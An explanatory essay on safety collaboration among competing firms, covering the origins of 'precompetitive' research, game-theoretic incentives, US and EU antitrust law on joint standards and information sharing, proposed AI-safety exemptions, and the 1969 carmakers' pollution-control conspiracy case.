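# Safety Collaboration Among Competing Firms and Its Limits

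## Why rivals share safety work, and the two ways it goes wrong

Competing firms sometimes work together to make their products safer while still competing over price, features and customers. Car makers have pooled crash data, airlines have pooled flight records, and drug companies have compared toxicity results. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, both frontier developers (companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models), tested each other's models.

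Such work is usually called precompetitive collaboration, in which rivals work together on knowledge or tools that they all need and don't intend to compete on. A laboratory test for liver damage is a simple example, because every drug company needs one and patients don't choose a medicine because its maker had a better test.

### Where the term came from

The term "precompetitive" owes a good deal to politics. In early 1981 a forum of twelve large European technology companies and the European Commission drew up a plan for joint research, and the Commission offered to pay half the cost if the research was "precompetitive". Drawing on the Commission's archives, Salén and Ballor (2026) explain in *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* that this condition made the plan look like a shared technology programme to governments that might otherwise have seen it as Brussels taking over industrial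 policy. The commissioner in charge, Etienne Davignon, kept the Commission's own competition department out of the planning.

The resulting programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984 without a settled boundary on the research it covered. Veronesi (1983) had complained in a report to the European Parliament on the proposal that nobody had yet defined "pre-industrial" research precisely. The Council of the European Communities (1988) nonetheless listed cooperation in "pre-competitive R&D" among the programme's aims when it adopted ESPRIT's second phase. American chip makers had meanwhile formed Sematech, a research consortium with an initial budget of about $200 million. The federal government paid a little under half, according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* (2011).

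Drug companies later broadened the idea. *Pre-Competition* (Contreras and Vertinsky, 2016) found no single accepted definition in the industry and a growing tendency to treat the boundary as something firms could choose. One plan would have treated all drug development as precompetitive through Phase II trials, the mid-stage tests in patients. At a workshop recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), a participant named Eck warned that if companies shared work that late, a jointly developed drug shown to work in patients would immediately become generic, and no company would then pay for the final trials.

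Contreras and Vertinsky also warn that the label has no legal force in the United States, where they found no statute, agency guideline or court ruling that defined it. In their view, the label misleads firms by reassuring them about early research that may harm competition and deterring them from later work that would help it.

Their example of a careful arrangement is the SNP Consortium, set up in 1999 to map common variations in human DNA. Its founders were ten drug companies, two technology firms and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity. The consortium published its data to everyone and gave members no early access. Its chairman came from outside the member firms, and its rules banned members from exchanging competitive information. Members could still patent whatever they later discovered with the map. By 2001 researchers had located 1.4 million variations against a target of 300,000,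 helped by large amounts of data from the public Human Genome Project. A consortium on serious drug reactions later used the design as a model.

### Six forms of collaboration

Safety work among rivals comes in at least six forms, and some come much closer than others to the things firms actually sell.

Firms can pool data, which helps most where accidents are too rare for any one company to learn from its own. They can develop test methods together, such as crash tests or, in AI, evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. A company that discovers an attack or a dangerous flaw can warn the others before it reaches them. Firms can also test each other's products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this exposes blind spots specific to one developer, but considers it a shortcoming that OpenAI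 and Anthropic tested only models already released to the public. Finally, firms can set minimum standards that each member commits to meet.

The sixth form is an agreement to hold products back until they meet some condition. It fits the definition above poorly, because firms compete on what they release and when. Lawyers call it an output restriction, which is an agreement among competitors to make, develop or release less, or to do so later. Felstead sees little legal risk when one developer pauses on its own, but considerable risk when several sign a contract to pause, because US courts ordinarily condemn output restrictions without weighing the reasons for them.

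### What a rival's safety is worth

A firm may gain from a competitor's safety because the damage from an accident spreads. Buyers who can't judge how safe a complex product is will treat one company's failure as evidence about the whole industry, and legislators may respond with rules that bind every firm. But if buyers can tell the firms apart, some will switch from the company that had the accident to its competitors. A firm therefore benefits from a competitor's safety only if an accident there would harm it more than the new customers would help.

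But firms also have reasons to keep safety work private. Staff must spend time preparing and explaining the data they share. A written account of a near miss can come up later in a lawsuit. Safety results may also reveal how a product works. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that research ideas, datasets and code are hard to separate from a company's product plans. Firms also worry about antitrust law, and in 2024 Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what coordination the law permits.

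Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a firm has developed a safety test, and sharing it would cut a rival's yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Such an accident would cost the sharing firm $5 billion in lost demand and new regulation, so sharing is worth 1% of that, or $50 million a year. If keeping the test to itself gives the firm a competitive edge worth $30 million a year, the firm shares the test and is $20 million better off. If the edge is worth $80 million, the firm withholds the test, because sharing would leave it $30 million worse off.

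The firm counts only its own losses. Suppose the same accident would cost everyone else, including bystanders, another $15 billion. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is then worth $200 million to society as a whole, but the firm with the $80 million edge still keeps the test to itself. Economists call the losses it ignores an externality. Because of them, voluntary sharing can fall short even when every firm calculates correctly.

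### The collective-action argument

Askell and colleagues, three researchers then at OpenAI, made a more general argument from incentives of this kind. It covers everything a company invests in safety, including sharing. Safety work takes time and money. If the first company to develop a system gains the most, each company can improve its chances of being first by cutting that work. Its rivals then cut theirs to keep up, and all of them end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. This is a collective-action problem because every firm would be better off if all of them kept to a decent level of safety, yet each expects to do better by doing less.

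Drug companies also race to market without a general collapse in safety. According to the paper, the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive in older industries, which limits how far competition can lower safety. AI companies faced weaker pressure from all three.

The formal part is a game between two firms. Call *a* the payoff to a firm when both cooperate, *b* its payoff when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects on a cooperating rival, and *d* when both defect. If *p* is the probability it assigns to the rival cooperating, the firm should cooperate when

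*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Firms are therefore more likely to cooperate when they trust each other more (a higher *p*), share a larger gain from cooperating (*a*), lose less if the other lets them down (*b*), gain less from letting the other down (*c*), and do worse when both defect (*d*).

The same inequality fits the sharing example. Take the firm with the $80 million edge, and suppose the rival has a test of its own that would be worth $100 million a year to the firm. The firm's gains, in illustrative millions of dollars a year, are then:

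| | Rival shares | Rival withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares | 70 | −30 |
| Firm withholds | 100 | 0 |

If the rival faces the same payoffs, both firms would prefer mutual sharing to mutual secrecy. But each firm does $30 million better by withholding whatever the other does, so trusting the rival to share isn't enough to make sharing worthwhile. This changes if a firm that takes a test without giving one loses $50 million, perhaps because the rival shuts it out of the next exchange. Its payoff then falls from $100 million to $50 million, and sharing becomes the better choice whenever the firm thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to reciprocate. Repeated dealings can create such a penalty, which is why Askell and colleagues think their one-shot game errs towards pessimism.

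The argument applies only as far as its assumptions hold, and the paper states them openly. It assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first, while citing research that latecomers often do better. If speed is worth little, there is no race to the bottom. It treats companies as if they cared only for profit, which the three researchers assume as a worst case but do not believe. It treats cooperation as all or nothing, though real firms can invest more or less in safety, and it supposes that firms defect on purpose, though some may simply fail to see the danger. It also assumes that each firm understands perfectly what the other is doing. That assumption seems the weakest for AI, because an outsider can't easily tell how carefully a company has tested its model. Three of the paper's four remedies address it directly or indirectly: correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals' interests,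 doing research together, and opening development to more scrutiny. The fourth is rewarding high standards and penalising low ones.

Companies could agree to stop undercutting each other on safety and still race on research. The hard parts are limiting the agreement to safety and deciding how much safety it should require.

### Collusion

A price war is also a collective-action problem. Each seller would earn more if all of them kept prices up, but each cuts prices anyway. Customers benefit from the cuts, so antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end them. Firms that agree to escape a race may therefore be protecting the public or exploiting it, and they would welcome the agreement in either case.

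Collusion is the first way safety collaboration goes wrong. Firms can collude deliberately, using safety as an excuse to delay a costly improvement that they would all otherwise have had to make. Collusion can also begin unintentionally, when engineers who meet to compare test results reveal competitively sensitive information. This means facts that help rivals avoid competing, such as prices, costs, release dates or product plans. A firm that knows its main competitor won't release anything before the autumn has less reason to hurry or to cut its price.

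One precaution is to use a trusted intermediary, an independent body that receives rivals' confidential data and returns only pooled or de-identified results. If ten manufacturers report their fault rates to it, one of them can learn that its rate is twice the average without learning which competitor has the lowest. Sharing this way also reduces the competitive edge a firm gives up, which changes the calculation in the earlier example.

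The protection weakens as the group shrinks. With two contributors of equal size, each can work out the other's figure from the average and its own. Using an intermediary also does not make every agreement harmless. Felstead considers a scheme in which AI developers each sign up with the same auditor and all pause when any of their models fails a test. He thinks this may work like a joint output restriction even if the developers never speak to each other.

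### The lowest common denominator

The other failure, a lowest-common-denominator outcome, can happen even when every firm acts in good faith. Rivals who set a standard together must agree on how strict to make it, and they may settle on one no stricter than the least willing member would accept.

Suppose five firms are willing to accept 100, 80, 60, 50 and 20 hours of safety testing before each product release. If they must agree unanimously, the standard is 20 hours, because the last firm vetoes anything higher. If a majority decides, and each firm votes for whichever proposal is closer to its own figure, the standard is 60 hours. This is the figure of the middle firm, known as the median voter, and it prevails because it wins at least three of the five votes against any other proposal.

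What the standard then does depends on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a minimum that members may exceed. A ceiling is a limit they agree not to exceed. Suppose that, left alone, each firm would test for exactly as long as it is willing to accept:

| Agreement | Hours tested by the five firms | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 80, 60, 50, 20 | 310 |
| Floor of 20 | 100, 80, 60, 50, 20 | 310 |
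| Floor of 60 | 100, 80, 60, 60, 60 | 360 |
| Ceiling of 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 100 |

The unanimous floor adds no hours, although all five firms can now advertise that they meet an industry standard. It would do some good if the most reluctant firm had planned only 5 hours and accepted 20 because the others were bound too, as the collective-action argument describes. The majority's floor adds 50 hours, but only while the two outvoted firms stay in. If they leave, the standard binds three firms that already met it, and the total drops back to 310. Easy terms keep everyone in but lead to adverse selection, where a badge attracts the firms with the most to hide.

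A ceiling combines both failures. The least willing firm sets the level, and the agreement stops the most careful firm from competing on safety. A floor can also become a ceiling without anyone agreeing to it. If customers and regulators treat 20 hours of testing as good enough, a firm that tests for 100 earns nothing from the other 80, and someone there will eventually question the expense.

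## What antitrust law allows competitors to do together

In the United States, whether competitors may agree on a minimum standard or compare test results depends mainly on Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts have long read Section 1 to ban only unreasonable restraints, because every contract restrains the people who sign it and a literal reading would outlaw most business. A judge hearing a case against competitors first asks whether they made an agreement, then whether it is a kind that courts condemn outright. If it isn't, the judge asks whether it harms competition more than it helps.

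### Section 1 step by step

An agreement under antitrust law doesn't have to be signed. An understanding reached over dinner is enough, and a court can infer one from how firms behave. But acting alike is not by itself an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged little more than parallel behaviour by telephone companies. So a developer that simply adopts a rival's published safety test hasn't made an agreement, but if the two first promise each other to adopt it, they have, and an antitrust case against them can proceed.

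Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are usually per se illegal, which means that a court condemns them without weighing their effects or the reasons for them. Felstead gives examples that a safety team might think harmless. Two developers could agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that both can keep paying for safety research. Or one could take business customers and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work. Both agreements would probably be illegal despite the developers' good intentions.

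Courts occasionally decline to apply this rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court weighed the reasons for a limit on televised college football because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. The Court still ruled against the NCAA. Felstead thinks developers who relied on an independent auditor and objective tests could try a similar argument. That argument looks hard to win, since an AI company can sell a model without any agreement with its rivals.

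Most other agreements go through the rule of reason, in which the court weighs benefits to competition against harms. The Supreme Court set out the usual order of proof in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). Suppose five developers agree to publish the results of a common safety test, and a start-up sues them:

1. The start-up must show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance that buyers now pay more or have fewer models to choose from.
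2. If it succeeds, the developers must show a benefit to competition, perhaps that buyers can compare the safety of different models for the first time.
3. The start-up can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have worked as well, such as letting anyone run the test.

In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited an estimate that about 90% of rule-of-reason cases since 1977 had ended at the first step because the plaintiff hadn't shown enough harm to competition. A safety project is therefore much more likely to survive a legal challenge if the court applies the rule of reason instead of the per se rule.

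### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can both bring civil cases. The department can also bring criminal charges, though it mostly reserves them for price-fixing, bid-rigging and market division. Executives convicted under Section 1 face up to ten years in prison. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their states' own antitrust laws. But customers, competitors and other private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits.

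Under the Clayton Act of 1914, private plaintiffs who win collect treble damages (three times their actual loss) plus their lawyers' fees. Each defendant is liable for the whole amount, and the Supreme Court decided in 1981 that a defendant who pays can't make the others contribute.

Suppose an agreement among five developers costs their customers $40 million. The court triples the damages to $120 million. If four developers settle early for $5 million each, the court subtracts their $20 million from the tripled amount, and the fifth owes the remaining $100 million, although an equal share of the original loss would have been $8 million. A company lawyer who sees even a small chance of that liability has good reason to turn down a safety project, particularly when most of its benefits go to people outside the company.

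### Why "competition is unsafe" is a weak defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule that barred members from discussing fees with a customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that bidding on price would push engineers to do cheap, dangerous work on bridges and buildings.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether the engineers' ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The Court reasoned that Congress had assumed competition improves quality and safety as well as price. Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is harmful. The Court also declined to make an exception for dangerous products, since that would largely repeal the Sherman Act.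 Firms that think their industry needs less competition must ask Congress. In 1986, the Court applied the same reasoning to dentists who had jointly refused to send X-rays to insurers and defended this as protecting patients.

The collective-action argument made by Askell and colleagues starts from the claim that competition can lower safety. It is the best economic reason for AI developers to cooperate, but it would be one of their weakest defenses in court. They would have a stronger defense if they argued that a common test helps customers compare products, or that pooled research produces safety tools none of them could have built alone.

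Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which argues for an exemption for AI security work, accepts that public-safety justifications do badly even under the rule of reason. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the same case, warning that if enforcers could weigh safety against lost competition, they would be judging matters outside their competence, and other industries would soon ask them to consider other social goals too.

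### How firms have used safety standards against rivals

The Court also had practical reasons to be suspicious. In two cases from the 1980s, firms used a safety code to keep a competitor's product out of the market.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a widely adopted code for boilers. In the early 1970s a small company called Hydrolevel was winning customers with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel, after a short delay, when the water ran low. A vice-president of the dominant seller, McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay would meet the code. ASME passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted a reply implying that such devices were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply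 to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's device.

In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for treble damages after volunteers rigged an interpretation of its existing code. ASME hadn't approved the scheme or gained from it, but the volunteers had acted with the authority of their positions, and the justices thought liability would push standards bodies to watch their volunteers more closely. A shared AI evaluation would constantly raise similar questions of interpretation, such as whether a model's answer counts as dangerous, and the people best able to answer them often work for the competitors.

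*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a vote on a safety standard. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the National Fire Protection Association to approve it in its model electrical code, which many states and cities turn into law. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers broke none of the association's rules, but a jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million in damages, before tripling.

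Allied Tube, the largest of the steel makers, replied that it had only been trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the association was a private body whose voters included people with money at stake. The Court also noted that a product standard is in effect an agreement not to make or buy certain products. Courts tolerate such agreements when a fair procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result.

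### What Congress has protected

Congress has tried several times to reassure firms that want to work together. It first did so in 1984 with the National Cooperative Research Act, whose supporters argued that fear of lawsuits was holding back American technology. In 1993, Congress extended the act to joint production and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

The Act covers theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of basic engineering techniques, prototypes, and the collection and exchange of research information. If firms do this work under a contract, a court must judge it under the rule of reason and can't treat it as a per se offence. The firms can also limit their liability to actual damages instead of treble damages by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing. The agencies then publish a notice naming the members and the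 venture's aims. In the earlier example, notification would have reduced the damages from $120 million to $40 million.

The Act doesn't protect exchanges about costs, prices or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. It also doesn't protect agreements that restrict what members sell or that divide up a market. Felstead concludes that joint work on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would probably qualify for protection, but an agreement to pause development probably would not. Protection also requires a contract, and Just Security's essay argues that researchers who have found an urgent flaw can't wait for lawyers to form a joint venture.

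In 2004 Congress gave standards bodies similar protection when they develop voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures with a right of appeal. A body that files a notice faces only actual damages, but this limit does not cover the companies that take part in it. A company in McDonnell & Miller's position would therefore still face treble damages, even if a body in ASME's position had reduced what it owed by filing.

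The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closer to a real exemption. It allows private companies to exchange technical information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, without violating antitrust law. The exchange must serve a cybersecurity purpose. Price-fixing, boycotts and sharing future competitive plans remain forbidden.

The cyber information-sharing law expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, through government funding bills, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law, will accept a long renewal only with an amendment on government pressure over online speech. The latest extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections extended through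 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The lapse is a rough test of how much such a law matters. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share information about cyber threats, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, but it fits the idea that legal protection matters most before firms are used to working together.

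### What the agencies have said

A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance through the department's business review procedure. The department may answer that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. A favourable letter states only its present intention, and the department can still sue later. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both processes can take months, so they suit a planned consortium better than an urgent warning about a flaw.

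For more general advice, firms used to rely on the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000). Under these, the agencies applied the rule of reason even to some agreements that might otherwise be per se illegal, provided they were reasonably necessary to a genuine joint project. The guidelines also contained "safety zones", a kind of safe harbour (conduct that a law or agency declares in advance to be lawful or exempt from challenge). One covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and another covered joint research if at least three independent projects could serve as substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier developers much. The research zone also fits safety work badly, because a test is most useful when everyone adopts it, and then there may be no substitutes left.

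The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, arguing that the guidelines no longer reflected case law or business practice. They offered no replacement and, according to Mondaq's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, encouraged businesses to read the statutes and court decisions instead. Andrew Ferguson, by then chairman of the FTC, later complained that this had "left millions of businesses in the dark".

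In February 2026 the two agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. In its announcement, the FTC invited comments by 24 April on topics including algorithmic pricing, data sharing, joint licensing and labour agreements. The announcement didn't mention AI safety, but the research organisation RAND and several other groups asked for guidance on it in their comments. In July the agencies were still working on the update, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, as Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported.

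### The European rules

The European Union reaches similar results under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an American agreement. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile operators, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors could be enough to establish one. Article 101 also lists limits on technical development among the restrictions it forbids, and the European Commission relied on this in 2021 against car makers that had held back emissions technology. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

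An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable, and the firms must not be able to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned. The firms must prove that the agreement meets all four conditions.

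The phrase "technical progress" seems to leave more room for a safety argument than anything in *Professional Engineers*, and a safer product can count as a benefit to consumers. But the last condition applies however large that benefit is, so an agreement that ended competition among all the leading AI developers would fail even if it made their models safer.

EU block exemptions spare firms from having to show that common types of agreement satisfy Article 101. The one for research and development, in force since July 2023, covers competitors whose combined share of the relevant markets is no more than 25%. All of them must have full access to the final results. They lose the exemption if they fix prices, limit output or sales, or stop a member from doing independent research in unrelated fields. Firms above the 25% limit may still collaborate, but they must show that their agreement satisfies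 Article 101. Large frontier developers working together could easily exceed that limit.

The Commission also publishes guidelines on standards, which give European firms the kind of current official advice that American firms lost in 2024. A standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms.

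### Does legal uncertainty stop safety work?

In November 2025, Felstead argued that most safety collaboration is probably lawful already. He saw little serious risk in companies testing each other's models, sharing incident reports or developing models together for safety research, and he expected courts to uphold most such projects under the rule of reason. Enforcers also have limited staff and don't investigate rivals merely for meeting. But a company under commercial pressure may decide that the collaboration isn't worth even a small risk of investigation.

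The evidence for this deterrent comes largely from people who want the law changed. Just Security's essay, written by people who helped draft the proposal it defends, reports that developers' employees often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of collaboration. It also cites testimony by Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation (training one model on another's outputs). His testimony is more specific and therefore better evidence than a general complaint, although he too speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption.

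Other facts suggest that the law has a smaller effect. Just Security's essay concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also limit cooperation. According to Felstead, no developer had yet asked the Justice Department for a business review. He suggests that they feared the department would refuse to answer, leaving them more exposed than before. Still, if the law were the main obstacle, one might expect some of them to have tried.

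Felstead proposes several remedies:

- Congress could amend the 1993 Act to cover narrowly defined safety pauses, or pass an exemption for AI risks modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law.
- The agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or a shorter policy statement like the one they published on cyber threats in 2014.
- The Justice Department could invite developers to apply for business reviews.

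Guidance would be quicker than legislation, but it does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The cybersecurity precedent suggests that this matters, because Congress still found it necessary to legislate 20 months after the agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing.

### The proposed exemption and the case against it

The Law Reform Institute, an American non-profit, had already drafted the exemption Felstead favoured. Its proposed Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act, written in May 2025, would have exempted exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a risk from a frontier model. The agencies could still have sought a court order against anticompetitive conduct.

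A longer version reached Congress in July 2026 as the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It lists the risks it covers, including weapons development, theft of models and loss of human control over an AI system. Unlike the 2025 provision, it expressly covers agreements to delay AI development or release, if the companies notify the Justice Department first. Companies that rely on the exemption must prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. They also need internal controls on how staff use what they receive.

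These conditions make the exemption harder to abuse, but they also remove some of the certainty it was supposed to provide. A developer that warns a rival about an attack may want both to protect the public and to spare the industry a scandal. It would have to persuade a court, possibly years later, that the second motive hardly mattered.

Opponents doubt that an exemption is needed. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts about one in November 2026, most of those who replied opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One recalled a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards, as juries found in *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*. Others expected Congress to write rules that would soon become outdated as technology changed. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not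 put safety first. However, the Chamber had asked about agreements to slow or coordinate new releases, so the answers are weaker evidence against an exemption limited to sharing information.

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, takes a position close to Felstead's on current law, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Ferguson is more suspicious of the companies. He questioned their sincerity in asking for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

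An antitrust exemption for most information sharing would mainly confirm what courts would probably allow anyway, so the dispute is about whether the added certainty is worth the risk of abuse. An exemption for agreements to hold back products would change the law much more, because courts ordinarily condemn such agreements.

### Four activities sorted

Suppose three frontier developers want to do four things together. The table gives a likely reading of American law for each.

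| Activity | Likely treatment | Best available protection | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging reports of model vulnerabilities | Rule of reason | The 2015 cybersecurity law, for some reports | Adding product plans or customer data |
| Building a joint test suite | Rule of reason | The 1993 Act, with notification | Limiting what members may sell |
| Agreeing a minimum test | Rule of reason if the process is fair; per se if it disguises a limit on output | The 2004 law, for the standards body only | Excluding rivals, or setting a ceiling |
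| Sharing release dates | Rule of reason for the exchange; per se if they agree on timing | Almost none | Any discussion of waiting for each other |

Vulnerability reports are the easiest case. A useful report describes the attack, the conditions under which it works and a possible fix, and none of this helps a rival set prices. The 2015 law probably protects the report if the attack lets someone break into a computer system. It is less clear whether the law covers a report on how to get a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen. Daniel thinks the existing definitions could be read to cover much of what AI companies need to share, while Just Security's essay argues that they don't cover the new risks.

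A joint test suite fits the 1993 Act well. The developers sign a contract, file their notice, and build the tests together. Each then runs the tests on its own models and decides alone how to respond to the results. In Europe, they would first check whether their combined market share exceeds 25%. If it does, they would assess the project under Article 101's four conditions.

Once competing developers agree that every model must pass a minimum test, they are restricting what each of them sells. They could defend this by arguing that customers can't judge safety themselves and need a reliable mark, since that is an argument about making competition work, but not by arguing that rivalry makes everyone careless. Suppose the test costs $5 million to run. A large developer could easily afford it, but a start-up might never release a model, and it would have a plausible complaint if the large developers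 had designed the test among themselves. The defence would be stronger if the process were open and involved outside experts, and if developers had cheaper ways to comply and were free to exceed the minimum.

Release dates are competitively sensitive, and most safety work doesn't require them. An American court would probably apply the rule of reason to an exchange of dates alone, but it could also treat the exchange as evidence of a secret agreement on timing. The 2015 cybersecurity law expressly lists exchanges about future competitive planning among the conduct it does not protect. The 2026 Senate bill copies most of that list but omits this item, so developers sharing dates under the bill would be protected only if they could prove that they had no other purpose. If an outside tester needs the dates to plan its work, each developer can give the tester its own date in confidence, without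 telling the other developers.

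## Car makers that agreed to hold back cleaner technology

In January 1969 the US Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors of agreeing on when to fit pollution controls to new cars. The accusation concerned a joint research programme the companies had started under pressure from California officials. In 2021 the European Commission fined German car makers over joint work on cleaning diesel exhaust. In both cases the engineers had good reasons to meet, and the authorities did not challenge some of the joint work.

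### The smog programme and its free licence

In the early 1950s researchers identified car exhaust as a source of Los Angeles smog, and California officials pressed the car makers to reduce it. The companies worked on the problem together through the Automobile Manufacturers Association. In July 1955 they signed a cross-licence that let each company use the others' current and future patents on pollution controls without paying royalties.

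General Motors' *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), which the other defendants joined, gives the companies' reasons. No law yet required pollution controls, and buyers had little reason to want a part that raised a car's price, could affect its performance and did nothing visible for the owner. The industry also needed an agreed way to measure exhaust before anyone could tell whether a device worked.

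The cross-licence made inventions easier to share but gave each company less reason to develop them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company spends $10 million on a device that a state then makes compulsory. If its rivals sell 5 million cars a year and pay a royalty of $2 on each, the company recovers its money in a year. Under the cross-licence, its rivals can use the device for free, so each company has a reason to wait for another to develop it.

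The companies also prevented an inventor from gaining by launching first and advertising a cleaner car. Judge Real (1973), in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, described an understanding, reached through the association's engineering committee, that no company would publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all of them agreed. The slowest member could therefore hold back the rest. Real nevertheless thought the cross-licence itself was lawful.

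The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California has an appendix listing hundreds of papers that the companies prepared or exchanged in the late 1960s. Many dealt with measurement, such as how to test for nitric oxide or check one laboratory's readings against another's, but others dealt with the cars themselves. On 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors each presented a paper on emission controls for 1970 models. Knowing what its rivals plan for a coming model year lets a company judge how little it can do without falling behind them. The Justice Department sued 24 days after the papers were presented.

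### What the Justice Department alleged

The government brought the case, *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It alleged that since 1953 the companies had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on them from outsiders. Fifteen states soon made largely the same charges. The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970) sets them out in detail:

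- The companies would install new controls only on a date they had all agreed.
- They would appraise outside inventors' patents together, and an inventor who licensed one company would have to offer the others equally good terms.
- They would limit publicity about their research.

One of the alleged delays involved a part that cost the buyer between $5 and $10, according to TIME's *Autos*. Engines leak some unburned fuel past the pistons into the crankcase, the housing around the crankshaft, and older cars vented it into the air. The part, which General Motors had developed, fed this fuel back into the engine to burn. The states alleged that the industry could have installed it nationwide on 1962 models, and that some companies were willing to, but that in 1961 they all agreed to wait until the 1963 models. American factories built 8.6 million passenger cars in 1966, so a delay of even one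 model year would have put millions of cars on the road without the part. The states also alleged that the companies agreed in late 1962 to delay an improved version, which California had signalled it would make compulsory.

The third alleged delay concerned exhaust controls. The Justice Department claimed that executives had lied when they said it was technologically impossible to install the controls on all 1966 models. California had passed a law requiring approved exhaust controls from that model year, and four independent manufacturers had spent about $20 million developing devices, as an earlier TIME article reported. The state approved devices from all four. The car makers then equipped their 1966 models with their own systems. The government said they did so only because outsiders had shown it was possible.

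Firms outside the programme competed to supply the market that California's law had created for cleaner exhaust, even though drivers may not have wanted to pay for it. This is the best evidence against the companies' claim that their agreement had no competition to reduce.

The car makers denied any wrongdoing. In their brief, they pointed out that they had put crankcase controls on cars sold in California from the 1961 models, two model years before the state required them, and had extended them nationwide without any federal requirement. Chrysler warned that the lawsuit would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work that the government claimed to want. Both points may be right, but neither answers the charge, because an industry can act before the law requires it to and still stop its fastest member from going further.

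### A settlement without a verdict

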